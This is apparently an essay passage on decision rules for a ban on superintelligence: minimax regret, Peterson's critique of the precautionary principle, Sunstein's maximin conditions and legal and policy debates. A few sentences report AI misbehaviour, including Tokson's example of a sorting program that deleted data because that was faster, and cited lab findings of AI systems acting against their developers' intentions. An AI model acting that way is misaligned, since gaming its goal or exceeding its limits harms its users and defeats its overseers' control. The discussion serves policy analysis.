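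An official who wanted to keep the ban could therefore propose the research programme with no intention of funding it. Supporters of a launch could then propose scrapping all safety rules, which might have a payoff of 14 if the technology is safe and −20 if it isn't. Nobody would adopt this proposal, because its largest regret is 25, but it raises the ban's largest regret to 14 and leaves the largest regret from permitting at 13. The authority therefore goes back to permitting the launch. Anderson and Zachary warn of the same kind of gaming when a planner uses regret to choose among projects that competing firms have submitted.

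A new proposal changes the regrets of the others only if it is the best option in at least one state. Minimax regret therefore meets Milnor's tenth condition, which requires only that adding any other kind of option leave the ranking of the existing ones unchanged. An authority that calculated regrets would not be swayed by such an addition, but *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) points out that people can be. In one experiment it describes, 36% of participants gave up $6 for a good pen, but 46% of a second group did so when the offer also included an ugly pen that almost nobody wanted.

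A defender of minimax regret can reply that regret *should* depend on what was available. If the technology is unsafe, an authority that kept a ban has reason to reproach itself only if it passed over something better, such as a research programme that would have worked. Ordinary choices can also reasonably depend on which options are available. A polite guest may leave the last apple in the bowl but take one when there are two, and Schwarz mentions politeness as one of the published objections to requiring that added options never matter.

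The defence is convincing for options the authority could have adopted. With superintelligence, people often disagree about which options those are, since nobody knows whether a research programme could make the technology safe or whether other governments would join it. An authority using this rule would need to settle the list of options before anyone calculated the regrets, and to require evidence that each one is feasible. The midpoint threshold in the worked example holds only when the list has exactly two options.

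### Peterson's proof against the precautionary principle

Most statements of the precautionary principle are too vague to test against conditions like Milnor's. The philosopher Martin Peterson made several versions precise in a 2006 article, *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, and proved that they conflict with other principles of rational choice.

Under the strictest version of the precautionary rule, the decision maker must prefer whichever act is less likely to cause a catastrophe, and must be indifferent if the chances are equal. Suppose one launch plan has a 3% chance of ending in permanent loss of control and a 1% chance of ending in extinction, and a second plan reverses these chances. Both have a 4% chance of catastrophe, so the decision maker must be indifferent between them. But if extinction is the worse outcome, the first plan is clearly better because it makes extinction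 less likely. A defender of the rule can avoid this result by using severity to break ties.

Peterson's weakest version is harder to escape. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four conditions that together produce a contradiction:

- **Precaution.** Prefer the act less likely to cause a catastrophe, provided that the catastrophes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough.
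- **Trade-offs.** Some increase in the chance of catastrophe can be exactly offset by better prospects among the ordinary outcomes. Peterson calls this the Archimedean condition.
- **Dominance.** Never prefer an act if another does at least as well in every state.
- **Order.** The decision maker can rank all acts, and the ranking is transitive.

A numerical example shows how the trade-off condition, precaution and transitivity conflict. Imagine a launch plan with a 5% chance of catastrophe. By the trade-off condition, some riskier plan offers enough extra benefit to be exactly as good. If the extra risk is already "large enough", precaution ranks the riskier plan lower, which contradicts the two being equally good. If the extra risk is only 0.1 percentage points, similar trades can be repeated, and after fifty of them the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Each plan is as good as the one before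 it, so by transitivity the last is as good as the first. But an authority that counts a doubling of the risk as large enough must prefer the first.

Stefánsson (2018) shows in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that it is enough for the benefits to sometimes at least make up for the extra risk. They need not offset it exactly, and his argument does not rely on dominance. This answers the objection that nobody with only rough ideas of likelihood could identify an exact offset.

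Boyer-Kassem objects to the proof on three grounds. One is that it assumes a known list of outcomes, but many people want the precautionary principle to cover dangers nobody has listed, such as the damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. Stefánsson accepts this limit but notes that nobody has a precise decision rule for such cases.

Boyer-Kassem also argues that Peterson's version compares acts only by their single most likely catastrophe. In his example, a repair team must fix a leaking reactor. To add some numbers, suppose one method would kill the team in a single state with a probability of 10%, and the other would kill it in any of five states, each with a probability of 4%. The second method is twice as likely to kill the team (20%), but Peterson's version ranks it higher because 4% is less than 10%. Stefánsson replies that the five states should be merged, since the outcome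 is the same in each, and that the principle should apply only where each act has one possible catastrophe. Boyer-Kassem answers that the five deaths could differ slightly, which brings back the problem of splitting states, because nobody can then say which states to merge.

His most important objection is to the trade-off condition. Someone who adopts the precautionary principle thinks some outcomes are so bad that ordinary benefits cannot make up for them, and so has no reason to accept the condition. In a second article, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), Boyer-Kassem concludes that the theorem only shows where precaution departs from cost–benefit analysis.

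He is right as a matter of logic, but an authority that avoids the problem this way could never accept a "large enough" increase in the risk of catastrophe, however many lives superintelligence might save. The ban would therefore last until the risk from launching was negligible or hardly greater than the risk from waiting. Stefánsson doubts that many people would accept this, since most endorse AI research despite warnings that it makes a catastrophe more likely.

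Stefánsson shows that if the authority instead ignores any risk below a cut-off such as 1%, its preferences can stay transitive, but it can no longer judge policies separately. Suppose it considers ten independent projects, each with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. Each passes on its own, but together they carry a risk of about 4.9%. The authority would therefore have to assess in advance everything it was ever going to permit, which Stefánsson considers impossible.

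### Outcomes that cannot be compared

Defenders of the precautionary principle might also hope that Peterson's proof fails where people cannot compare the outcomes. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, removes most of the assumptions behind this hope. Stewart allows that the authority may be unable to say which of two events is likelier, or whether a given number of cured diseases makes up for a given risk of extinction, and assumes only that it can pick at least one acceptable option from any list.

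The conflict remains when Stewart replaces the trade-off condition with the much weaker claim that, in at least one pair of options, the one sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe is still acceptable. This claim is close to a direct denial of the precautionary principle, so the proof is short and not very surprising. It is still useful because it shows that a defender of the principle can't accept even one such trade without producing the contradiction.

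Incomparable outcomes can also leave the authority with no verdict. Suppose it recognises two legitimate ways of weighing cures against extinction. One ranks permitting first, a single supervised project second and the ban last, and the other reverses that order. Stewart discusses a family of choice rules under which an option is acceptable if at least one legitimate ranking puts it first. Permitting and the ban would both be acceptable, but the supervised project would not.

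Stewart suggests using the two kinds of reasoning in sequence. The authority first keeps every option that has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the range, then applies maxmin expected value to those options. If the only choices are permitting and a safe ban, the result is the same as under maxmin alone, but with more options it can differ. In the regret example, permitting is best when the probability that the technology is unsafe is below about 46%, and the research programme is best above that, so the plain ban is never best. An authority that knows nothing about the probability therefore discards the plain ban, which maxmin alone would choose, and picks research, whose worst payoff is −1, compared with −8 for permitting.

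### Plans the authority would not carry out

These conditions all concern a single decision, but an exit condition is a promise about a later decision. An authority that uses maxmin expected value may break that promise even when nothing unexpected happens.

As in the worked example, let a successful launch be worth 1 and a catastrophe −9, so that launching breaks even at a 10% chance of catastrophe. Suppose experts agree that superintelligence has a 20% chance of being unsafe but disagree about secret projects. Some think that if the technology is unsafe, a secret project will certainly cause a catastrophe within a year. Others think there are no such projects. Assume that a secret project does nothing if the technology is safe, and that inspections end the danger from such projects after the first year. The authority can announce now that it will lift the ban after a year without catastrophe,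 or that it will keep the ban permanently.

If a maxmin authority plans to lift the ban after a year, an unsafe technology leads to catastrophe through either a secret project or the permitted launch, so the plan is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 whether or not secret projects exist. If it plans to keep the ban, the worst case is that secret projects exist, which gives −0.2 × 9 = −1.8. The authority therefore promises to lift the ban. After a year without catastrophe, the worst case is that there were never any secret projects, because the year then provided no evidence of safety and the risk of launching is still 20%. Permitting is now worth −1 and waiting is worth 0, so the authority breaks its promise and keeps the ban.

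The authority has abandoned its plan even though a quiet year is either good news about the technology or no news. It assumed the worst about secret projects when it made the plan, then made the opposite assumption when it had to carry the plan out. An authority that assigned a single probability to secret projects would have made the same choice both times.

One reply is that the authority should bind itself, for example with a law that ends the ban automatically after a quiet year. Another is that it should foresee its change of mind and consider only plans it would carry out. The second approach makes the authority consistent but leaves it with the permanent ban, whose worst case it initially considered inferior.

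The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a third solution in 2003, which is to widen the original set of probabilities until the conflict disappears. Here the authority would have to allow for both a 20% chance of a secret catastrophe in the first year and a 20% risk from launching if that year is quiet. The plan to lift the ban is then worth −2.6 in the worst case, so the authority prefers the permanent ban from the start. But the wider set implies a total chance of up to 36% that the technology is unsafe, although all the experts had agreed on 20%.

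### Evidence that widens the range

New evidence can also widen a probability range, whatever the evidence turns out to be. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, which they called *dilation*, in 1993.

Suppose everyone agrees that a planned system has an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe. This is below the break-even point of 10%, so the authority is ready to lift the ban. Researchers then invent a test that half of all systems pass, but nobody knows whether the feature it detects is a sign of danger or of safety. If every unsafe system passes, the chance of catastrophe after a pass is 8/50, or 16%. If none does, it is zero. The same range applies after a fail, so either result widens the estimate from 8% to 0–16%, and a maxmin authority keeps the ban. Permitting the system was worth 0.2 before the test, and the authority knows it will keep the ban if it sees the result,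 so it would give up as much as 0.2 to avoid seeing it.

Some philosophers reply that the wider range fairly describes what the authority knows, because it now has evidence it cannot interpret. They are right, but that doesn't make it reasonable for a regulator to pay to avoid a test result. Discarding the probabilities that fit the evidence worst doesn't help, because a pass had the same 50% chance under every candidate probability. Minimax regret does better, since the midpoint of 0–16% is still 8% and the authority goes ahead.

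A maxmin authority can reduce the problem by finding out how reliable a test is before using it. If researchers could show that no more than 60% of unsafe systems pass, the chance of catastrophe after a pass would be at most 9.6%. The authority would then lift the ban after a pass and keep it after a fail.

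## Sunstein's conditions for maximin and the dispute over AI regulation

Few defenders of maximin recommend it for every decision. The philosopher John Rawls, who made the rule famous, called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would have in it. He thought they would use maximin because their situation has three features:

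- They cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or can do so only very unreliably.
- They care very little about anything they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options they would turn down have possible outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the argument for maximin was strongest when all three conditions held to a high degree. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned them into the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle, under which regulators should take precautions against the worst case when the three conditions hold.

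Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two options. Under A, you receive $100 or someone shoots you. Under B, you receive $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B is the sensible choice. The example depends on the extra $50 being unimportant. If A offered a cure for your child's fatal illness instead of $100, many people would hesitate to choose B.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be "realistic", since otherwise a regulator could invent a disaster for any activity. He thought climate change met his conditions because nobody could predict its costs reliably, they might be catastrophic, and the world economy could afford to cut emissions. He said the same of genetically modified crops, though Sunstein now considers that example badly out of date. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the search for a single rule. It describes several precautionary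 practices from navigation and argues that together they match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does.

### Sunstein's four objections

Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, defends a modest version of Gardiner's idea in an article on regulation under Knightian uncertainty. He first considers four objections to it, starting with the one he finds weakest.

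One objection is that maximin is trivial when people care little about the gains they would give up by following it. If a society can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for a dollar, it should, and nobody needs a decision rule to see why. Sunstein largely accepts this. Real disputes are about expensive precautions, and he finds it implausible that anyone should care little about the cost of eliminating the worst case for climate change, because eliminating it would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty. If people care a lot about the gains they would give up, maximin needs some other defence.

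The next objection, which economists raised against Rawls, is that only someone infinitely risk-averse would choose by maximin. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) gives the example of a new heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term danger that the trials missed. A regulator using maximin would have to reject the drug. Sunstein rejects the objection because it assumes the probabilities that the regulator is supposed to lack. Refusing a gamble at known odds of 1 in 100,000 shows extreme risk aversion, but refusing one at unknown odds may not. He concedes that the objection has some force when the probability is known to fall within a low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%.

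*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown odds does, and that it can also support giving the worst case extra weight without ignoring everything else. A ban justified only by unknown odds loses its justification once researchers can measure the risk, whereas risk-avoidance might justify keeping the ban at a measured risk of 5% even when break-even is 10%.

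A more radical objection is that Knightian uncertainty doesn't exist. Milton Friedman, following Savage, held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Phillips-Robins applies this to policymakers. People who say that nobody can put a number on the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow still take the train, so they must think the chance is negligible. Policymakers also have to choose, since doing nothing is a choice.

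Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that wouldn't make those probabilities worth acting on. He seems right. An authority that keeps its ban when the break-even probability is 10% is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were above 10%. One can fairly ask whether the authority can defend that figure, but the figure is inferred from its decision and so can't be evidence for that decision.

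The last objection is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, and Sunstein accepts it. Regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities, such as 1–5%. But he thinks such uncertainty does sometimes arise and that AI may be an example. He sees no basis for saying whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

### What maximin gives up

Sunstein drops the requirement that people care little about the gains. He instead asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by following maximin.

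Sunstein imagines one option with a best outcome of 10 and a worst outcome of −5, and another with a best outcome of 15 and a worst outcome of −6. Maximin selects the first. He thinks this is attractive if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it hardly matters and 15 is much better than 10. His numbers can't fully measure value, because then the difference between −5 and −6 would by definition matter only a fifth as much as the difference between 10 and 15. They are more like sums of money, and the authority still has to decide how much they matter.

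In a second example, a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cause a $10 million loss. A regulator using maximin would ban it, but Sunstein would consider allowing it if the country could easily absorb the loss. When the downsides are similar and one option has an immeasurably better upside, he would even accept maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome.

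Sunstein describes this as a rough cost–benefit analysis that needs no probabilities. In the notation of the worked example, the authority compares *L* with *B*, as it would under minimax regret if it knew nothing about the odds. But Sunstein requires more than *L* exceeding *B*. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, neither option offers hugely greater gains, and following the rule doesn't require an extreme sacrifice. When the possible gains and losses are both enormous, he offers no simple rule and relies on judgment.

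Cost matters partly because a society faces many hazards at once. Sunstein imagines ten or more that could be catastrophic but have unknown probabilities, and an equal number that would be bad or extremely bad and have known probabilities of up to 90%. Eliminating any one of them is expensive. Under maximin, the society pays to eliminate the potential catastrophes first, and may have nothing left for a lesser disaster with a 90% chance of happening. If the catastrophes are equally bad and the society can't afford to eliminate them all, maximin doesn't help it choose among them either. A ban on superintelligence might use little public money, but it could deprive the society of tools for dealing with the other hazards.

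Sunstein also finds some indirect support in Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer's 1992 study of how people want to distribute goods and services. Most participants rejected both Rawls's principle, under which inequalities must benefit the worst-off, and simply maximizing the average. They preferred to maximize the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. People with similar views about catastrophe would insist on protection from ruin but would not give up everything else for small improvements in the worst case.

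The study shows what people prefer, which may not be what is rational. A government can also guarantee a minimum income by topping up incomes that fall too low, but nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will be safe. The authority would have to decide how small a probability of extinction was close enough to a guarantee, and it would need an estimate of that probability.

### Narrow AI and the gains from superintelligence

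Superintelligence easily meets Rawls's condition about unacceptable outcomes, and the spread of expert estimates suggests it also meets the one about unknown probabilities. The dispute is about whether people can reasonably care little about the gains they would give up. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety, and he warns regulators not to overlook best cases that "may promise miracles". But he also lists AI among the threats that justify strong protective measures when waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

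In the original table, the ban is worth 40 out of 100. It avoids a loss of 40 but gives up a gain of 60, so it fails Sunstein's test. The result can change if the ban covers only superintelligence and spares narrow AI, which is built for particular tasks such as reading medical scans or predicting protein shapes. The ban then gives up only what superintelligence could add to those systems.

Suppose narrow AI could deliver a share *s* of the 60-point gain. The ban is then worth 40 + 60*s*, and the break-even probability falls to 0.6 × (1 − *s*).

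| Share of the gain from narrow AI | Value of the ban | Gain given up if superintelligence is safe | Loss avoided if it is not | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| half | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| two-thirds | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| nine-tenths | 94 | 6 | 94 | 6% |

The ban comes close to Rawls's ideal conditions in the last row because it gives up little and avoids a great deal. Maximin lacks this support in the first row. People who expect specialized tools to cure most diseases will put *s* near the bottom of the table. Those who think superintelligence's main benefit would be discoveries beyond any team of people with narrow tools will put it near the top. Nobody can measure *s* in advance, although each success or failure of narrow AI provides some evidence about it.

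Regulators would also have to decide whether to exempt systems that are neither narrow nor superintelligent. A general-purpose model that writes software and plans experiments could provide many of the benefits, but it could also help someone build a superintelligence in secret. Exempting such models would make *s* higher than banning them would, but it may also increase the danger during the ban.

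### Tokson against Narayanan and Kapoor

Tokson (2024), a law professor at the University of Utah, argues for applying maximin to AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. He says that when the risk of catastrophe is uncertain but nontrivial, the rule favors meaningful regulation over both laissez-faire and waiting to see. As evidence that the risk is nontrivial, he cites a survey in which he says most AI experts gave a chance of at least 10% to human extinction or something equivalent. The 2023 survey described earlier doesn't support "most", because its median was 5%, but many of its respondents did give 10% or more.

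He was writing against Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should reject restrictions on AI development. One of their reasons, based on political legitimacy, is that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, especially when the costs would fall more heavily on some groups, such as companies that rely on openly released models.

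They illustrate how controversial the estimates are with a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave at least 12%, and a quarter of the forecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the published chart.

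Tokson replies that their principle of legitimacy would invalidate a large share of existing law. He also thinks extinction is less unprecedented than they claim, because forecasters can divide it into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the estimates to get a probability of extinction. As evidence about whether AI will become generally superhuman, he cites systems that already outperform people at some tasks. On whether such a system would pursue the wrong goals, he cites a program that was supposed to sort data quickly but deleted it because that was faster. As evidence of what might follow, he notes that since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have gone extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

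This method works only if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and even then the resulting range can be very wide. Suppose the evidence puts the first step at 50–90% and each of the other two at 10–50%. The product is anywhere from 0.5% to 22.5%, so an authority with a break-even of 10% still can't tell whether the probability is above or below it. Dividing the problem into steps helps people see where they disagree, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that AI extinction has no reference class.

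Tokson's proposal is also much milder than maximin would require. He called SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, a small step in the right direction. The governor vetoed it later that month. Safety requirements might make extinction less likely, but they would not make it impossible, so under strict maximin they are no better than having no rules. Tokson's argument works better as a case for reducing a serious risk when the sacrifice is reasonable. He concedes that regulation could be unjustified if AI's uncertain benefits outweigh its uncertain harms, so his case again depends on what people would give up.

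Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that fit a range of possible risks and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. This resembles robust satisficing, which favors the option that does acceptably well across the widest set of plausible circumstances. But robust satisficing also requires a policy to do acceptably well if the risk is high. Permitting superintelligence fails this requirement in the worked example, because it is worth −2 if the chance of catastrophe is 30%.

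They try to avoid this difficulty by claiming that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. But that claim is also a prediction about unprecedented events, so it needs the same kind of support as the forecasts they reject. Their point about legitimacy can also be used to support restrictions. Someone who loses business because of a ban can reasonably reject the belief that superintelligence is dangerous, but someone who could die in a catastrophe can also reasonably reject the belief that it is safe. Which objection should prevail depends on whether a government is responsible only for the limits it imposes or also for the dangers it allows companies to create.

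### Cost–benefit analysis and Circular A-4

Phillips-Robins offers an alternative to both positions in his essay for the Institute for Law and AI. He wants federal agencies to give numerical estimates of the costs and benefits of rules about catastrophic risks, along with a detailed written justification. He proposed writing this into Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance to agencies on regulatory analysis.

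The circular has changed twice since Phillips-Robins proposed amending the 2003 version. OMB replaced that version in November 2023. Then an executive order, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directed OMB to revoke the replacement and reinstate the 2003 version. Cordes (2026), a peer reviewer of the 2023 draft, confirms that the replacement was rescinded in January 2025. The 2003 version is therefore back in force.

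The 2003 version of the circular suggests that agencies consider deferring a decision while they gather missing data, and warns that delay also has costs. Deferring favors the policy already in place, since developers carry on if there is no ban yet and keep waiting if the decision is whether to lift one. The circular also applies only to formal rulemaking by agencies, so Congress could pass a ban without following it.

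Phillips-Robins has two main complaints about maximin. The first is that it often gives no guidance, for instance because no policy can completely rule out a devastating pandemic. The second is about Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic. He argues that officials need probabilities to set a threshold of plausibility, and that once they have those they might as well do a cost–benefit analysis.

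This objection to Gardiner is serious but slightly overstated. Someone might be confident that the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000 without being able to say whether it is 2% or 30%. They could then treat the threat as realistic without being able to calculate an expected value. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject even that lower bound, since they think nobody can rule out a chance as low as one in a million.

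Putting numbers on everything also creates difficulties. Phillips-Robins cites the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner's estimate that extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. The break-even probability of extinction would be about 1% if a safe superintelligence were worth $6 trillion more than the ban, and about 9% if it were worth $60 trillion more. The decision therefore depends heavily on the value assigned to a safe superintelligence, which is as speculative as the risk.

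He also worries that an extreme loss can dominate the calculation even when its probability is tiny. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a minute chance of destroying the Earth, and if extinction is bad enough, that chance alone could have justified a ban. He therefore treats the numbers as a starting point and asks agencies to support them with a plausible written case. This is a sensible safeguard, but it weakens any numerical exit condition. An official who disliked the result could give the written case more weight than the figures, and so keep the ban after the estimated risk fell below break-even or lift it before then.

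### A duty to regulate in international law

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the law already requires states to act. It first argues that precaution has become a general principle of international law, no longer confined to the environment, and cites treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and European Union court rulings that apply it to public health. It then combines this principle with the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states must protect people from dangerous activities, such as running a waste site or a reservoir near homes, even when the threat is only potential. The paper argues that this duty covers any serious threat to life, whoever creates it, so governments would also have to supervise private AI companies.

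Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the first step is open to dispute. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general principle of international law, and some scholars still think it applies only to the environment. The argument from the right to life is stronger, since human rights bodies have accepted duties to prevent uncertain harms. But the duty is to set up a legal framework with licensing and supervision, and governments have some freedom in how they do this. Druzin and colleagues don't specify what form AI regulation should take. A ban could satisfy the duty, but so could a strict licensing system under which some company eventually builds superintelligence.

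Druzin and colleagues come closer to an exit condition when they discuss the burden of proof. Under a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, countries that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea had to report scientific studies showing that the dumping would not be hazardous. They think AI developers should carry a similar burden, because developers have the most information about their own systems. The authority would then lift its ban when a developer proved its system safe.

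They concede that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it in a 2010 case about pulp mills. They also oppose releasing a system until its potential adverse effects are "fully understood". Taken literally, that standard would make the ban permanent, because nobody fully understands the effects of a complex technology before people use it.

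Druzin and colleagues answer critics who rely on Sunstein's earlier attacks on precaution by pointing out that his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* also supports an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle". Under that principle, regulators leave a large margin of safety against potential catastrophes of unknown probability and look for the cheapest way to provide it. The principle supports regulating AI, but it supports a ban only if nothing cheaper provides enough safety. In his later article, Sunstein also asks whether the precaution is worth its cost.

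### Ending a ban under Sunstein's test

Sunstein's test gives an authority a reason to start a ban, but no condition for ending it. The authority could end the ban when the conditions for maximin no longer hold, but the ban might still be right for other reasons. Suppose better evidence narrows the probability range to 25–30%. This is close to ordinary risk, so the authority no longer needs maximin. But if the break-even probability is 10%, keeping the ban still has the higher expected value.

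The benefits lost by waiting are a more promising trigger, because they can change even if nobody learns anything about the danger. A fifty-year ban prevents far more benefits than a one-year ban, so the same ban could pass Sunstein's test as a short measure and fail it as a long one. But an authority that considers only the coming year will always find that the loss is small compared with extinction, and may renew the ban indefinitely. If it considers the whole period it expects the ban to last, the loss may look too large from the start. Sunstein's two questions don't determine which period to use.

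An authority that wanted an exit condition would have to choose the period and the numbers itself. For example, it could announce that it will estimate the ban's cost over the next ten years at every renewal, and will stop relying on maximin once that cost exceeds a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. Evidence that narrow AI had stopped producing important benefits would hasten that change, and new cures from narrow AI would delay it. After giving up maximin, the authority would still need another rule to decide whether to lift the ban.

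## Arguments that precaution never reaches a decision

An authority looking for that rule could go back to the precautionary principle. But the principle might keep it from ever deciding, either because every option violates the principle or because there is always more to investigate. The principle can also be too permissive, allowing a series of small risks that add up to a large one.

### Risks on both sides

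Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts weak versions of the principle. He argues against the strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

Regulation has risks of its own. Long drug trials protect patients from unsafe drugs, but other patients die waiting for drugs that work. A country that gives up nuclear power to prevent accidents may burn more coal instead. The strong version of the precautionary principle counts against the precaution as well as the original activity, so it "forbids the very steps that it requires", as Sunstein (2005) puts it in *Laws of Fear*. Other critics complain that the principle would bankrupt any society that followed it. Sunstein thinks they overlook that the principle would also require precautions against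 bankruptcy.

He argues that people find the principle helpful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. They dislike losing what they have more than they like gaining something new, and they tend to believe that nature is benign. Once a ban on superintelligence was in force, both tendencies would favor keeping it. People would not feel the lack of undiscovered cures as a loss, and a world without superintelligence would seem safe because it is familiar.

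### Steel's reply

The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, takes the charge seriously and rejects several popular answers to it. One is to ignore any danger that falls below a minimum standard of evidence, but this fails when the dangers of the precaution meet the same standard. Another is to consider only the danger that prompted the decision. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent an infection would then ignore the spread of resistant bacteria, and Steel sees no justification for that. A third is that governments have a stronger duty to avoid doing harm than to prevent it. This doesn't help either, because a government that imposes a harmful regulation is also doing harm.

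Steel's own answer is proportionality, which has two requirements. *Consistency* means that a version of the principle cannot justify a precaution that it also counts against. A version specifies how serious the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what the government should do in response. *Efficiency* means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

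According to Boyer-Kassem's (2019) review of Steel's book, one version of the precautionary principle that Steel favors would phase out or heavily restrict any activity that could lead to catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. Developing superintelligence seems to qualify. If the worst effect of a ban is slower economic growth, the ban passes the consistency test and the authority can keep it. But if a ban could also plausibly drive development into secret projects with no safety research, one of which would cause a catastrophe, the same version counts against the ban. It then justifies neither the ban nor a launch, so the authority has no verdict even though Steel has removed the contradiction.

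The authority could respond by changing the version, which Steel allows, to require some scientific evidence of the danger instead of a plausible mechanism. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites laboratory findings of AI systems behaving in ways their developers had tried to prevent. If there is no comparable evidence about secret projects, the ban passes. Supporters of a launch could instead require evidence from past catastrophes of the same kind. AI has caused none, so their version would not support a ban.

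Steel also says that people should avoid versions of the precautionary principle under which scientific uncertainty leads to paralysis. This doesn't settle which version to use, because each side's version gives a verdict and the verdicts conflict. Boyer-Kassem finds Steel's account convincing but concludes that applying it requires further value judgments. Here, whether the ban stays depends on a value judgment about what evidence to require.

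### Choosing the lower chance of catastrophe

*Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* turns Steel's approach into a formal rule. An authority using the rule picks the option with the lower probability of catastrophe, as if it were comparing infinite losses of different sizes. It considers ordinary costs and benefits only to break a tie. *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023) extends this approach to cases with several possible catastrophes.

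Choosing the less risky option answers Sunstein's objection, because the authority can decide even when both options are dangerous. But the authority needs to know the probabilities, and it would have to choose between risks of 4.9% and 5.1% without considering how many lives superintelligence might save. If the estimates ranged from 1% to 18% for the launch and from 0% to 5% for the ban, it would need another rule to determine which option is less risky.

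The authority also has to define a catastrophe. Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, grants that extinction either happens or doesn't, but other harms come in degrees. In his example, a government deciding whether to lock down during a pandemic counts a certain number of intensive-care patients as catastrophic. Its advisers at first agree that the number will stay just below this threshold, so the economic gain from staying open can justify the risk. Then the least trusted expert predicts one more patient, which would reach the threshold. Because he might be right, no economic gain is now large enough to justify staying open.

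A long ban on superintelligence raises the same difficulty, because deaths from diseases that the technology might have cured would accumulate. If catastrophe begins at 100 million deaths, a single additional death could turn the ban from an ordinary harm into a catastrophe. Stefánsson argues that if the threshold is left vague, the authority could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or find that no option is permissible, which is the paralysis that the formal rule was supposed to prevent.

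### Munthe's black hole

Even an authority that escapes this paralysis has to decide when it knows enough. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, calls a lack of relevant facts a "knowledge gap". Someone facing one must either decide anyway or delay to learn more, and must then choose how much time and money to spend on learning. Institutions usually set a somewhat arbitrary stopping point. Courts follow rules of procedure, and drug regulators specify what evidence a company must submit. This is acceptable because, at some point, deciding matters more than being surer.

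Munthe thinks this solution breaks down for "ultimate" harms, which would destroy everything or almost everything of value. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An ultimate harm is so bad that even a vague and distant possibility of it is a strong reason to investigate.
2. Every investigation leaves some uncertainty.
3. The remaining possibility is still a possibility of ultimate harm, so no other use of time or money is important enough to justify stopping.

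Addressing the danger then uses up every available resource. An authority with a ban in force does the equivalent if it orders another study each time one ends and keeps the ban in the meantime.

The third step is the weakest, because the value of another study depends on how much it reduces the risk as well as how bad the harm would be. In the worked example, a catastrophe was nine times as bad as a successful launch was good. Suppose another year of research gives up 2% of the benefit of a launch that will eventually go ahead. The year is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points, so the authority could reach a point where it should stop researching. But if the catastrophe is a million times as bad as success is good, a cut of about two in a hundred million is enough, and nobody could show that another year of research would achieve less than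 that. Munthe's challenge therefore works even when the loss is finite, provided it is very large.

### Pascal's wager and Häggström's replies

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers even if they doubt that God exists, because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs a finite loss. Munthe uses a version in which churchgoing protects people from eternal torment in hell. He says those who urge action on existential risks should explain either where the precautions stop or why they don't go to mass.

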